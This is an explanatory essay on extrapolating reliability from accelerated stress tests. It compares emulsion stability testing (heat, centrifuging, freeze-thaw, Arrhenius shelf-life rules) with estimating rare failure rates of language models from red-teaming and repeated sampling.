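# Predicting the long-run reliability of deployed AI from accelerated stress tests

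## Accelerated tests and the assumption behind them

An accelerated test exposes a product to harsher conditions than ordinary use so that it fails sooner. The tester then uses those failures to estimate how the product would perform in ordinary use. Engineers apply the method to bearings, adhesives, circuit boards and light-emitting diodes, and makers of food and cosmetics use it to test shelf life.

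They do this because they are short of time. A face cream may have to stay smooth for two years, but its maker has to decide whether to launch it after weeks or months of testing. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) describes a communications satellite whose builders may have only eight months to test parts that must then work for 10 or 15 years. AI developers have a similar problem, measured in queries instead of years. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a typical evaluation set has hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day.

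The more reliable a product is, the less testing it under ordinary conditions helps. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses memory chips as an example. Their failure rates are measured in parts per million per thousand hours, so a test of reasonable length on an affordable number of chips will produce few failures or none. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of failures and very little on the number of units tested. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of failures, so halving it takes four times as many failures. A test in which 5 of 10 units fail is therefore more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 do.

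### Emulsions and language models

An emulsion consists of fine droplets of one liquid spread through another that it does not mix with, as in milk, mayonnaise or hand cream. The two liquids tend to separate, but emulsifiers, which are proteins, soap-like molecules or solid particles, slow this by forming a protective layer around each droplet (Li, Luo and colleagues, *Food-Grade Emulsion Gels as Nutrient Delivery Systems*, 2026). ISO's *Guidelines for the characterization of dispersion stability* (2013) define an emulsion's stability by the change in one or more physical properties over a given time, so someone still has to decide how much change counts as a failure.

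A language model answers a prompt, or query, by generating text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, and a prompt that looks safe after one try may not be. Jones and colleagues use the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that one sampled answer to a given query shows a particular behaviour. They found many queries where this probability was below one in a hundred but not zero, including requests for harmful instructions that the model refused on most tries. Some testers deliberately search for prompts that make a model misbehave, a practice called red-teaming.

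Answering a query does not wear a model out the way time on the shelf ages a cream, so "accelerated test" may not be the right name for anything done to a model. The International Electrotechnical Commission's current standard, *Methods for product accelerated testing* (2023), covers software as well as physical products. NIST's definition is stricter and requires a physical process of change or degradation that depends on the stress. By that definition, stress-testing a model is at best analogous to accelerated testing.

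### Conditions, factors, modes and mechanisms

The use condition is the ordinary condition that a product or model meets in service, and the prediction is about that: a bathroom shelf, say, or the everyday requests of a chatbot's users. A stress is a condition that the tester sets harsher than in use so that failures come sooner or more often, such as an oven at 45 °C or a batch of hostile prompts. The acceleration factor (AF) connects the two:

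AF = life under use conditions ÷ life under stress

Escobar and Meeker give the case of a bearing in a washing machine. At 8 loads a week its median life is 12 years. At 112 loads a week the median falls to roughly ten months, so the acceleration factor is 14. In cosmetics the factors in common use are smaller. The trade blog Chemists Corner offers the rule of thumb that eight weeks at 45 °C predict a year at room temperature, a factor of 6.5. The trade magazine Cosmetics & Toiletries asks for a six-month accelerated study to confirm that an unopened product will keep for at least 30 months, a factor of 5. (Formulators who want something better than a rule of thumb usually turn to the Arrhenius equation, which relates the speed of a process to temperature.)

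A language model has no lifetime in this sense, so for AI the acceleration factor is the failure rate under stress divided by the failure rate in use. If hostile prompts produced a bad answer once in 50 tries and ordinary prompts once in 50,000, the factor would be 1,000. This definition agrees with the one based on lifetimes when failures arrive at a constant rate, because the average life is then one divided by the rate. A factor of 1,000 would worry a reliability engineer. Escobar and Meeker cite R. A. Evans, who wrote in 1991 that factors of 10 are not unreasonable but that much larger ones "tend to be figments of the imagination". Evans was writing about hardware, and his limit may not apply to software, but the larger the factor, the more the forecast depends on estimating it correctly.

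A failure mode is what an observer sees when something fails, and a failure mechanism is the process that produced the failure. If a torch does not light, the mode is the same whether the battery has run down or the contacts have corroded. Suppose somebody leaves a hundred torches in a hot, damp cupboard for a month and finds that thirty of them no longer work. This result is of little use for predicting failures among torches kept in kitchen drawers until somebody opens the thirty to see why they failed. If damp corroded their contacts, while torches in drawers mostly fail because their batteries run down, the experiment measured the wrong mechanism.

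The same gap exists in both products above. A layer of oil on top of a lotion may mean that droplets have merged, or only that they have floated up intact. A model may give a harmful answer because it misread the request, or because of a trick in a prompt that it read correctly. The dominant mechanism for a given condition is the one that causes most failures under that condition.

### From harsh to mild, and from few to many

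A forecast from an accelerated test can involve two extrapolations, from harsh conditions to mild ones and from few trials to many. Escobar and Meeker note that accelerated tests always extrapolate in stress and often in time as well. Tests of physical products tend to involve both extrapolations. For example, a manufacturer may keep twenty jars at 45 °C for eight weeks to predict how a whole production run will hold up at room temperature over two years.

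Jones and colleagues distinguish two reasons a test of a language model may miss a failure. The queries in deployment may differ in kind from those in the test, or there may only be many more of them. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one ordinary query in 100,000. A test of 1,000 ordinary queries will miss this 99 times out of 100, but a billion ordinary queries under the same conditions will produce about 10,000 dangerous answers.

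Extrapolating from few cases to many and extrapolating from harsh conditions to mild ones go wrong for different reasons and have different remedies. A larger sample helps only with the first, so an engineer can know the failure rate at 45 °C to three decimal places and still be badly wrong about the rate at 20 °C. Extrapolating from few to many assumes that the rare cases outside the sample continue a pattern visible among the worst cases inside it. Jones and colleagues forecast only the effect of scale, and assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

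Testers can sometimes avoid most of the problem of extrapolating from harsh conditions to mild ones by using the product more often without treating it more roughly. The washing-machine test works this way, since each of the 112 weekly loads is an ordinary load. ReliaSoft's *Introduction to Accelerated Life Testing*, a reference from a software vendor, gives the example of a washer normally used 6 hours a week, where running it continuously could cut the testing time 28-fold. Products that already run around the clock, such as computer servers, have no idle time to remove.

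Even a test that only speeds up use assumes that the number of cycles to failure stays the same. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Product Accelerated Testing* (2023), which reprints the 2013 edition of the IEC standard, lists ways this assumption can fail: a plastic part heats itself up, vibrations do not die away before the next load, or a software sequence does not finish before the next signal arrives. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) is inspired by highly accelerated stress testing, but its method is closer to faster use than to harsher conditions because it samples the same prompts repeatedly.

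### Measuring life and finding weaknesses

Engineers use "accelerated test" to mean two quite different things. A quantitative test estimates how long a product will last in use, or how often it will fail. The tester generally knows beforehand which failures matter and has a model, from physics or long experience, that links the stress to how quickly those failures occur. Engineers use a qualitative test to find weak points so that designers can remove them, and it gives no estimate of lifetime or failure rate.

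Highly accelerated life testing (HALT) is the best-known qualitative test. Testers raise temperature, vibration or some other stress well beyond the product's specification until something fails, then trace the cause and strengthen the design. The method draws on the experience that most of a product is usually very robust and a few components are much weaker than the rest. The name is misleading because the test finds the stress at which a design fails and provides no information on how long the product will last. For this reason, the Bureau of Indian Standards text expands HALT as "highly accelerated limit test" and calls the word "life" an error.

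Escobar and Meeker think it is very risky to forecast reliability from HALT data, because the manufacturer uses the results to change the product, and the data then describe a design that nobody will sell. A failure under extreme stress also may not need fixing. They cite a case from Wayne Nelson's 1990 textbook in which a company made a costly effort to remove a failure that high stress had induced and that would never have occurred in actual use. They recommend studying the root cause of every such failure and judging whether it could happen in service.

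Red-teaming, as developers usually practise it, is more like HALT than a life test. It produces a collection of prompts that worked, which developers can then train the model to resist. The collection shows that certain failures are possible, which is worth knowing before release, but it doesn't give a failure rate. The percentage of attacks that succeeded applies only to people who attack the way the red team did.

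### The unchanged mechanism

A quantitative test that extrapolates from harsh conditions rests on one assumption: the process that causes most failures under stress is also the process that causes most failures in ordinary use. NIST describes true acceleration as the same failures happening much more quickly, as if the stress had changed only the time scale. In symbols, if F<sub>s</sub>(t) is the probability that a unit under stress fails by time t, then the probability in use is

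F<sub>u</sub>(t) = F<sub>s</sub>(t ÷ AF)

so that a single number stretches the whole curve. This gives the tester something to check. Failure times from two different stress levels should follow curves of the same shape, which appear as roughly parallel lines on a probability plot. If the lines are not parallel, the stress has done more than speed up the clock. The check is weaker than it sounds. Escobar and Meeker warn that test data generally reveal only the most serious faults in an acceleration model, and typically reveal nothing about faults near use conditions, where the forecast applies.

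They also describe a case in which the assumption failed. Engineers tested light-emitting diodes at six temperatures and two levels of current. At the harshest combination, 130 °C and 40 milliamperes, a new failure mode appeared. The engineers first included those data in their analysis and got physically impossible estimates of life in ordinary use, and the final analysis excluded the data. It was lucky that the estimates were impossible, and I guess such luck is rare, because a wrong but plausible estimate would have looked like any other result.

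Emulsions are another example. Some manufacturers coat the droplets with whey protein. Li and colleagues explain that these proteins unfold above a certain temperature and expose parts that bind to one another, which can make the droplets clump. A product that reliably fails this way in the oven will not do so on a shelf that never gets that warm.

How strictly the assumption has to hold depends on what the tester can observe. Escobar and Meeker ask that a test generate the same failure mode as in the field. The torches show that this is not enough if "mode" means only what an observer sees. The Bureau of Indian Standards text sets a stricter requirement for a step-stress test, in which the stress rises at intervals. It requires that the test not change the failure modes, the mechanisms, or their relative prevalence. Few products with several mechanisms can meet that standard exactly. NIST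 notes that different mechanisms generally have different acceleration factors, so extra stress speeds some up more than others, and beyond a crossover the dominant one changes.

NIST's remedy is to sort the failures by type and analyse each type separately, with its own acceleration factor. To do this, the tester has to identify the mechanism behind each failure, which for a torch means opening it up. With a language model, the tester usually has only the text of the answer, which shows the failure mode but not the mechanism that caused it.

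Cosmetics makers often use accelerated tests without a full account of the mechanism. Cosmetics Europe's *Guidelines on Stability Testing of Cosmetic Products* (2004) mention tests at 37, 40 or 45 °C for one, two or three months as common practice, but acknowledge that very little generally applicable published research supports any specific accelerated method. The trade association advises manufacturers to keep production samples at room temperature and inspect them periodically after launch to check the accelerated forecast.

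## How emulsions break down, and what heat and centrifuging do to them

Physical chemists understand in fair detail how emulsions break down, though manufacturers' oven tests don't always use that knowledge. Tadros (2009), in *Emulsion Science and Technology*, lists five processes: creaming or sedimentation, flocculation, coalescence, Ostwald ripening and phase inversion. Several can occur at once in the same emulsion, and one often promotes another.

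Splitting oil into droplets takes energy because it creates more surface between the oil and the water. A tenth of a litre of oil, divided into droplets 1 µm (a thousandth of a millimetre) in radius, has about 300 square metres of surface. The mixture would release energy by separating back into two layers. An emulsifier puts an energy barrier in the way but does not remove the tendency to separate, so shelf life depends on how fast each breakdown process gets over or around that barrier.

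### Creaming and sedimentation

Oil is usually lighter than water, so the oil droplets in a lotion rise and gather at the top, as cream does on milk. Droplets heavier than the liquid around them sink, and the process is then called sedimentation. Either way the droplets stay intact. The drag of the surrounding liquid resists the movement, and for a lone droplet the two forces balance at a speed given by Stokes' law:

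v = 2 Δρ g r² ÷ 9η

Here v is the droplet's speed, Δρ is the difference in density between the droplet and the liquid, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), r is the droplet's radius, and η is the liquid's viscosity, or resistance to flow.

For a droplet of radius 1 µm, a density gap of 100 kg/m³ and a viscosity of 1 mPa·s (about that of water at room temperature), the speed is 2 × 100 × 9.81 × 10⁻¹² ÷ (9 × 10⁻³), or 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ metres per second. That is about 19 mm a day, so a droplet at the bottom of a jar 5 cm deep would reach the top in less than three days. *Emulsion Stability and Testing*, a technical brief from the contract laboratory Particle Sciences, treats creaming below 1 mm a day as negligible, though even that rate would add up to 73 cm over a two-year shelf life.

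Commercial lotions last because conditions in them are very different from those of a single droplet in water. A droplet's speed is proportional to the square of its radius, so halving the radius cuts the speed to a quarter. Crowding also slows the droplets. For moderately concentrated emulsions, Tadros multiplies the speed by 1 − 6.5φ, where φ is the fraction of the volume that the droplets occupy. At 10% oil, this reduces the 19 mm a day to about 7 mm. Creaming stops when the droplets are packed as tightly as they can be, which for hard spheres of equal size is somewhere between 64% and 74% of the volume.

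Thickeners such as xanthan gum do more than either. A rising droplet exerts only a tiny stress on the liquid around it, and under such a small stress a thickened liquid can have a viscosity of several thousand Pa·s. At 1,000 Pa·s, a million times the viscosity of water, the droplet in the example would rise 7 µm a year.

Creaming appears as a rich layer above a thin, watery one. Shaking the bottle usually remixes the layers, and *Review of High-Frequency Ultrasounds Emulsification Methods and Oil/Water Interfacial Organization* classifies both creaming and flocculation as reversible.

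### Flocculation

In flocculation, droplets clump together without merging. The van der Waals attraction, a weak force between all molecules that grows steeply at short distances, pulls them together. Some emulsifiers oppose it by giving the droplets electric charges of the same sign, so that they repel one another. Others coat each droplet with chains that are strongly attracted to water and resist being squeezed, an effect called steric stabilisation.

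Chemists measure the resulting barrier in units of kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. One kT is roughly a droplet's energy from random thermal motion. According to Tadros, a charged emulsion keeps its droplets apart if the barrier is above 25 kT and flocculates if it is below 5 kT. A barrier G slows clumping by a factor of about ½ exp(G ÷ kT), so small changes in it have a large effect. With no barrier, clumping would halve the number of 1 µm droplets in a 10% oil emulsion in 7.6 seconds. By the same formula, this would take nine minutes with a barrier of 5 kT, nearly five months with 15 kT and more than 8,000 years with 25 kT. Salt lowers the barrier because dissolved ions screen the charge. The distance over which the charge acts shrinks from 100 nanometres in very pure water to 1 nanometre in a solution of 0.1 moles per litre.

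When an emulsion flocculates, the user may notice that it has thickened or gone grainy. Flocculation can also make the emulsion cream faster, because a clump rises more quickly than its separate droplets would. However, Zografi (1982) argued in *Physical stability assessment of emulsions and related disperse systems* that flocculation gives an emulsion the mechanical structure it needs for the best stability. A test that breaks up this structure may remove what would have kept the product together on the shelf.

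### Coalescence

Coalescence is the merging of droplets. When two droplets touch, a thin film of water still separates them. The film drains, and its two surfaces ripple. If the crests of the ripples meet, the film ruptures and the droplets merge. Repulsion between the surfaces resists the rupture, and so does the elasticity of the emulsifier layer, which damps the ripples.

Tadros describes an experiment in which Biswas and Haydon let oil droplets rest against a flat oil–water surface coated with protein and timed how long they took to merge with the oil on the other side. They varied the acidity of the water, which changes the stiffness of the protein film. The time for half the droplets to merge closely tracked the film's stiffness and surface viscosity, and their equation also made this time proportional to the square of the film's thickness. Stability required a stiff film, but a stiff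 film could still fail if it was thin.

When film rupture between droplets is the slow step, a constant fraction of the droplets disappears per unit of time, so the logarithm of their number falls linearly. The product tends to become thinner, since larger droplets give a lower viscosity, and the user eventually finds free oil on top. Shaking by hand does not restore the fine droplets. Tadros warns that flocculation raises viscosity, so a steady reading may come from two faults whose effects cancel.

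### Ostwald ripening

Droplets can grow without ever touching. Surface tension puts the liquid inside a small droplet under higher pressure than the liquid inside a large one, which makes the small droplet slightly more soluble. Molecules of oil leave it, diffuse through the water and settle on larger droplets. The small ones shrink and vanish, and the average size rises. This is Ostwald ripening, and the cube of the mean radius grows linearly with time:

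r³ = r₀³ + (8 S γ V<sub>m</sub> D ÷ 9 ρ R T) × t

In this law, r is the mean radius at time t and r₀ is its value at the start. S is the solubility of the oil in water, as mass per volume, and γ is the interfacial tension, the energy needed to create a unit area of surface between the two liquids. V<sub>m</sub> is the volume of one mole of the oil, ρ is the oil's density, and D is the diffusion coefficient of its molecules in water. R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature.

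Because the cube of the mean radius grows at a steady rate, ripening seems to slow down over time. If the mean radius doubles in one month, the next doubling takes eight. Ripening also depends heavily on droplet size. Tadros puts the extra solubility of a 1 µm droplet at 0.1% or less, and the same formula gives up to 1% for a droplet a tenth as large. Tadros (2014), in *Formulation of Disperse Systems*, therefore names ripening as the major instability process of nanoemulsions, which have droplets of 20 to 200 nanometres. Random thermal motion keeps these droplets from creaming, and their films are too thick, relative to droplet size, to rupture easily.

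Low solubility is the main protection, so a formulator can add a little of an oil that hardly dissolves in water, such as squalane. It stays behind in the shrinking droplets, and its rising concentration there slows the loss of the rest of the oil. Without this added oil, a clear nanoemulsion would turn cloudy and, once the droplets were large enough, begin to cream.

### Phase inversion

Most lotions consist of oil droplets in water. In phase inversion, this reverses, and the lotion becomes water droplets in oil. This can happen when a formulator adds too much of the dispersed liquid, or when a change in conditions alters the emulsifier. An inverted lotion may feel greasy and no longer rinse off with water.

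Temperature matters most for emulsifiers with chains of polyethylene oxide, a common type that carries no charge. Water molecules bind to these chains when they are cool. Heating removes the water and makes the emulsifier more soluble in oil. At the phase inversion temperature (PIT), the emulsion changes from oil droplets in water to water droplets in oil. A tester can find this temperature by adding a trace of salt and heating the sample while measuring its electrical conductivity, which drops sharply once oil surrounds the water.

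Emulsions become unstable well before the temperature reaches the phase inversion temperature (PIT). *Stability of w/o type emulsions as a function of temperature* found that in water-in-oil emulsions near the PIT, the interfacial tension fell almost to zero and droplets coalesced very fast. Tadros reports that oil-in-water emulsions were relatively stable when their PIT was 20 to 65 °C above the storage temperature. For water-in-oil emulsions, the stable range is a PIT about 10 to 40 °C below the storage temperature.

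Sherman and co-workers proposed the PIT itself as a quick measure of stability. Tadros advises caution because the group's correlations covered very few emulsifiers and oils. Added salt also lowers the PIT, so a formulator has to measure it on the finished product.

### Heat

In the mildest case, heat only speeds up the existing processes. Water is about 60% as viscous at 45 °C as at 20 °C, so the droplet in the earlier example would rise 32 mm a day instead of 19. Ripening accelerates because diffusion is faster and oil usually dissolves more readily in warm water. A barrier of 25 kT at 20 °C is only 23 kT at 45 °C if heat doesn't change the barrier itself, and that alone makes flocculation about seven times faster.

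These factors differ a good deal. The industry's rule of thumb that eight weeks at 45 °C represent a year on the shelf assumes a factor of 6.5. For plain creaming in water, the factor is 1.7, so eight weeks at 45 °C would represent little more than thirteen weeks on the shelf. The next section covers how formulators calculate shelf life from these factors.

Heat can also change what holds the product together. Many creams contain waxes that solidify into a network and keep the droplets in place. Above the waxes' melting point, the network is gone and the droplets begin to cream. Some formulators match the density of the oil to that of the water so that Δρ is zero, but Tadros notes that the match holds at only one temperature. A lotion matched at 20 °C would therefore still cream in the oven.

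The protective layer around the droplets also changes at certain temperatures. Chains that repel one another in cool water begin to attract one another when heating makes the water a poor enough solvent for them. The emulsion then flocculates abruptly, at what Tadros calls the critical flocculation temperature. Whey proteins unfold and bind to one another, as the previous section described. Emulsifier molecules can also move from the water into the oil, which changes how much of the droplet surface they protect and brings the emulsion closer to inversion.

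An oven can do this damage without reaching the PIT. Suppose a lotion has a PIT of 55 °C. At 20 °C it is 35 degrees below the PIT, well within the range that Tadros gives. At 45 °C it is only 10 degrees below, and the droplets may merge quickly even though the emulsion has not inverted. The tester sees a layer of oil and may reject a lotion that would have kept for years.

Cosmetics & Toiletries similarly objects to the assumption that a formula that stays stable for three months at 50 °C will stay stable for two years at room temperature. At some critical temperature, a formula may go through a phase change that it would not undergo in ordinary storage for several years. Heat can also hide a weakness. Formulators sometimes add a dissolved polymer that pushes droplets into loose clumps, which slows creaming. Tadros explains that the polymer's coils shrink as they warm, so more polymer is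 needed for the same effect. An emulsion tested at 45 °C then has a different structure from the one in the shop, and whether the test overestimates or underestimates stability depends on the formula.

### Centrifuging

In Stokes' law, creaming speed is proportional to g, and a centrifuge replaces gravity with a much larger force. If creaming were all that mattered, a day at 1,000 g would equal 1,000 days on the shelf. An oven can't speed up the test nearly as much. Centrifuging also needs no change in temperature, so waxes stay solid and the emulsifier stays where it was. The tester can check the proportionality by measuring creaming rates at several rotor speeds. Because the force rises with the square of the rotor speed, the rates should lie on a straight line when plotted against the squared speed.

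This reasoning is less reliable for thickened products, even when creaming is the only change. By Tadros's formula, Δρ g r ÷ 3, the droplet in the example exerts a stress of about 0.0003 Pa under gravity and 0.3 Pa at 1,000 g. Most thickened liquids become thinner as stress rises. A droplet that a gum holds almost still on the shelf may therefore move freely in the centrifuge, speeding up creaming by far more than 1,000 times. Some gels do not yield at all under gravity, so centrifuging them causes a separation that storage never would. *Assessing and Predicting Physical Stability of Emulsion-Based Topical Semisolid Products* (Badruddoza, Yeoh and colleagues, 2023) discusses using analytical centrifuges, which track separation while the sample spins, to predict the shelf life of medicinal creams. It also discusses mathematical models of separation in liquids whose viscosity varies with stress.

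After droplets reach the top, the force keeps pressing them together. *Destabilization and phase separation of particle suspensions in emulsions* (2020) gives a pressure balance in which the pressure rises by Δρ × g × the fraction of droplets for every metre of height in the cream layer. For a layer 1 cm thick that is 70% droplets, with the same density gap as before, this comes to about 7 Pa under gravity and 7,000 Pa at 1,000 g. The pressure that keeps a droplet round is 2γ ÷ r, or 10,000 Pa for a droplet of radius 1 µm with an interfacial tension of 5 mN/m, a typical value with an emulsifier present. Droplets on the shelf therefore touch lightly and remain spheres, while droplets in the centrifuge flatten against one another, subjecting the films between them to pressures that would never occur in use.

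Centrifuging can break weak films between droplets. According to Particle Sciences, when an emulsion of limited stability is spun at low speeds, the cream rises, larger droplets appear at the top, and finally a separate layer of oil forms. Cosmetics & Toiletries warns that the force may cause coalescence that would not occur in normal storage. The oil layer alone does not show whether the centrifuge sped up a process already under way or started one.

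Strong films between drops can survive hard centrifuging. *Foamed emulsion drainage* (2017) reports that spinning an emulsion at 10,000 revolutions per minute for ten minutes, roughly 11,000 g if the rotor's radius was 10 cm, did not make the drops coalesce. Separate measurements of electrical conductivity fitted either squashed drops or a little merging, so the evidence against coalescence is not quite complete. *Characterization of the Micromechanics in a Compressed Emulsion System* describes silicone-oil droplets centrifuged for 20 minutes at 6,000 g and at 8,000 g. The emulsion otherwise keeps for at least a year without coalescing. Microscope images showed the surfaces of neighbouring droplets squeezed closer together than the microscope could resolve.

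Surviving the centrifuge is good evidence that a product's films are strong, but it is no evidence about Ostwald ripening. The ripening rate does not depend on gravitational acceleration, and the oil has little time to diffuse during a few hours in a rotor. A nanoemulsion could pass the test easily and still turn cloudy within months.

### Freezing and thawing

In a freeze–thaw test, the sample is repeatedly cooled in a freezer and warmed to room temperature or above. The cold affects the emulsion by forming crystals. It would be a poor way to speed up ordinary ageing, because it slows diffusion and thickens the liquid.

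*Factors affecting the freeze thaw stability of emulsions* works out the conditions inside a frozen sample that began as 20% oil, with 10% sugar in the water. At −20 °C, about 85% of the watery part has turned to ice. The droplets make up about 62% of the unfrozen material, and the sugar becomes similarly concentrated. The growing ice presses the droplets together, the dissolved substances alter the forces between them, and the films around them may rupture. *Kinetic Analysis of Freeze-Thaw Stability of Mayonnaise* adds that ice formation concentrates ions in the unfrozen water and changes its acidity, and that the crystals keep growing in storage and damage the films.

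The oil can freeze as well. *On the stability of oil-in-water emulsions to freezing* reports an experiment that cycled emulsions of chemically similar oils, with 10 to 18 carbon atoms, between 40 °C and −50 °C. The emulsions separated when the droplets and the water were solid at the same time, and small-molecule emulsifiers protected them less well than proteins did. The damage came from something close to partial coalescence, in which fat crystals from one droplet pierce its neighbour and join the two. The joined droplets form a network that collapses into free oil when the fat melts.

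Small changes in a recipe can decide whether an emulsion survives freezing and thawing. In *Effect of aqueous composition on the freeze-thaw stability of emulsions*, emulsions tolerated slight reductions in protein or sugar down to a critical point, below which the damage grew steadily. The proposed explanation is that the films between droplets must be strong enough to withstand the growing ice. The films face no comparable force in a bathroom cabinet at 20 °C, so a recipe just below the critical point could fail a freeze-thaw test and still be stable there.

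A product that does well under one stress may lose its lead under another. *Exploration of Natural Protein–Polysaccharide–Polyphenol Ternary Complexes from Grape Pomace* compared emulsions made at different acidities, and the one that did best when fresh and after heating lost part of its advantage after freezing and thawing. Particle Sciences advises against relying on freeze–thaw cycling alone, because it changes much besides creaming. The test is better justified for products that will be frozen in normal use, such as sauces that manufacturers freeze for transport.

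### Processes and stresses compared

In the table, "faster" means the stress speeds up a process already at work in ordinary storage. "New" means the stress introduces a process, or a cause of one, that would be absent in ordinary storage at a steady room temperature. Where a cell has both, which one applies depends on the emulsion's formula.

| Process | Heat | Centrifuging | Freeze–thaw cycling |
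|---|---|---|---|
| Creaming or sedimentation | Faster: the liquid thins. New: a wax network melts, or matched densities drift apart | Faster: speed rises with the force. New: droplets break free of a gel that holds them under gravity | Faster after thawing, if droplets have clumped or merged |
| Flocculation | Faster: more droplets get over the barrier. New: protective chains begin to attract, or proteins unfold | Faster: droplets crowd together. New: the load pushes them over a barrier that would have held | New: ice crowds the droplets and concentrates salt |
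| Coalescence | Faster: films drain sooner. New: the sample comes close to its PIT | Faster: droplets that were already merging do so sooner. New: the load bursts films that would have held | New: ice ruptures films, and fat crystals pierce neighbouring droplets |
| Ostwald ripening | Faster: oil diffuses more quickly and usually dissolves more | No direct effect | Slower in the cold |
| Phase inversion | New: an oil-in-water emulsion passes its PIT | None expected | New: a water-in-oil emulsion may cool past its PIT |

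## Calculating shelf life from heated samples

Heat speeds up creaming, flocculation and the other processes by different amounts, but a manufacturer usually wants a single number for how many months on the shelf a month in the oven represents. To get it, formulators borrow an equation that the chemist Svante Arrhenius proposed in 1889 for the speed of chemical reactions.

### The Arrhenius equation

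k = A exp(−E<sub>a</sub> ÷ RT)

Here k is the rate of the process and T is the absolute temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273.15). R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin. E<sub>a</sub> is the activation energy, the height of the energy barrier that molecules must cross to react. A is the rate the reaction would have if every molecule had enough energy to cross. As Waterman (2023) explains in *Mechanism Changes with High Temperature*, molecules at any temperature have a spread of energies, and only those with enough energy to cross the barrier react. Heating increases their share, and the rate rises more steeply with temperature when the barrier is higher.

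A product that degrades four times as fast lasts a quarter as long, so the acceleration factor is the rate under stress divided by the rate in use. Dividing one Arrhenius expression by the other cancels A:

AF = exp[(E<sub>a</sub> ÷ R) × (1 ÷ T<sub>u</sub> − 1 ÷ T<sub>s</sub>)]

T<sub>u</sub> is the temperature in use and T<sub>s</sub> is the temperature under stress. Because A cancels, the tester needs only these two temperatures and the activation energy, E<sub>a</sub>. This works only if A and E<sub>a</sub> are the same at both temperatures, which amounts to assuming that the mechanism does not change.

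### Rules of thumb

A common rule is that three months at 40 °C stand for a year at 25 °C, an acceleration factor of 4. Solving the equation for the activation energy gives

E<sub>a</sub> = R ln 4 ÷ (1 ÷ 298.15 − 1 ÷ 313.15) ≈ 72 kJ/mol

So the rule is accurate only for processes with an activation energy near 72 kJ/mol. At 50 kJ/mol the factor is only 2.6, so the same three months of heating correspond to about 8 months on the shelf, and a manufacturer who applies the rule overstates the shelf life by about four months. At 100 kJ/mol the factor is 6.9, and the three months correspond to about 21 months on the shelf.

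The same calculation works for other rules in the cosmetics trade, including one in Cosmetics & Toiletries' *With the Speed of Light* that three months at 50 °C equal two years at room temperature. The result depends on what temperature the manufacturer means by room temperature.

| Rule | Acceleration factor | Implied activation energy, room at 25 °C | Implied activation energy, room at 20 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
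| 3 months at 40 °C = 1 year | 4 | 72 kJ/mol | 53 kJ/mol |
| 8 weeks at 45 °C = 1 year | 6.5 | 74 kJ/mol | 58 kJ/mol |
| 3 months at 50 °C = 2 years | 8 | 67 kJ/mol | 55 kJ/mol |

The three rules agree well, and the five-degree difference between a warm room and a cool one affects the estimated shelf life more than the choice of rule does. Real storage temperatures vary by more than five degrees. *Expiration Dating and Stability Testing for Human Drug Products* (1985), a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for its inspectors, gives the range for controlled room temperature as 15 to 30 °C. With an activation energy of 72 kJ/mol, a product kept at the top of that range ages more than four times as fast as one kept at the bottom.

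Some testers skip the activation energy and use Q<sub>10</sub>, the factor by which a rate rises for every 10 °C:

AF = Q<sub>10</sub><sup>(T<sub>s</sub> − T<sub>u</sub>) ÷ 10</sup>

The 40 °C rule corresponds to a Q<sub>10</sub> of about 2.5. Q<sub>10</sub> falls slightly as temperature rises, even for a process that obeys the Arrhenius equation perfectly. With an activation energy of 72 kJ/mol, it is 2.9 between 5 and 15 °C and 2.4 between 35 and 45 °C. A tester who measures Q<sub>10</sub> on hot samples and applies it to cool ones will therefore predict a shelf life that is slightly too short, which is safer than predicting one that is too long.

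BioPharm International's *Assessing Shelf Life Using Real-Time and Accelerated Stability Tests* (2003) reports that testers typically set Q<sub>10</sub> at 2, 3 or 4, and gives the example of a product that lasts 32 days at 50 °C. With a Q<sub>10</sub> of 3, its predicted shelf life at 25 °C is 500 days. The prediction would be 181 days with a Q<sub>10</sub> of 2 and 1,024 days with a Q<sub>10</sub> of 4, so it ranges from six months to nearly three years depending on a value that is assumed rather than measured. The article treats the method as a rough approximation, useful for deciding which temperatures to test and for how long.

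### Measuring the activation energy

A more careful tester measures the activation energy on the product itself. Taking logarithms turns the Arrhenius equation into a straight line:

ln k = ln A − (E<sub>a</sub> ÷ R) × (1 ÷ T)

The tester keeps samples at several raised temperatures, measures how fast they deteriorate at each, and plots the logarithm of the rate against 1 ÷ T. The slope gives the activation energy, and extending the line to the storage temperature gives the rate there.

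BioPharm International works through a simulated case in which three production lots spend 300 days at four temperatures, and the product fails when it has lost 20% of its activity. It lasts 217 days at 35 °C and 24.8 days at 65 °C. The fitted activation energy is 15.4 kcal/mol (about 64 kJ/mol), and extrapolating the fitted line gives a shelf life of 572 days at 25 °C. The manufacturer would print the lower confidence limit, 561 days. That 11-day margin covers scatter in the measurements but not the possibility that the line bends between 35 and 25 °C, and simulated data can't show how often this happens with real products.

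The article gives two conditions for using the equation. Degradation must be zero-order (the product loses a constant amount per day) or first-order (it loses a constant fraction per day) at every temperature, including the storage temperature, and the same model must fit the results at each temperature. According to the article, meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee a correct prediction.

Errors also grow with the distance of the extrapolation. If a manufacturer measures a product's life at 40 °C and uses an activation energy that is 5 kJ/mol too high, the forecast for 25 °C will be 10% too long. If it measures at 80 °C, the same error makes the forecast 37% too long. Testing at higher temperatures saves time, but it requires a more accurate activation energy and more confidence that the product degrades by the same mechanism at both temperatures.

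### Why separation may not follow the equation

The Arrhenius equation describes molecules crossing an energy barrier, but some of the processes that ruin an emulsion have no such barrier. Creaming is the clearest example, since heat speeds it up mainly by thinning the liquid. Between 25 and 40 °C, the viscosity of water falls about as much as it would with an activation energy of 16 kJ/mol. For a thin lotion that fails by creaming, three months at 40 °C therefore equal about four months at 25 °C, rather than the year given by the common rule.

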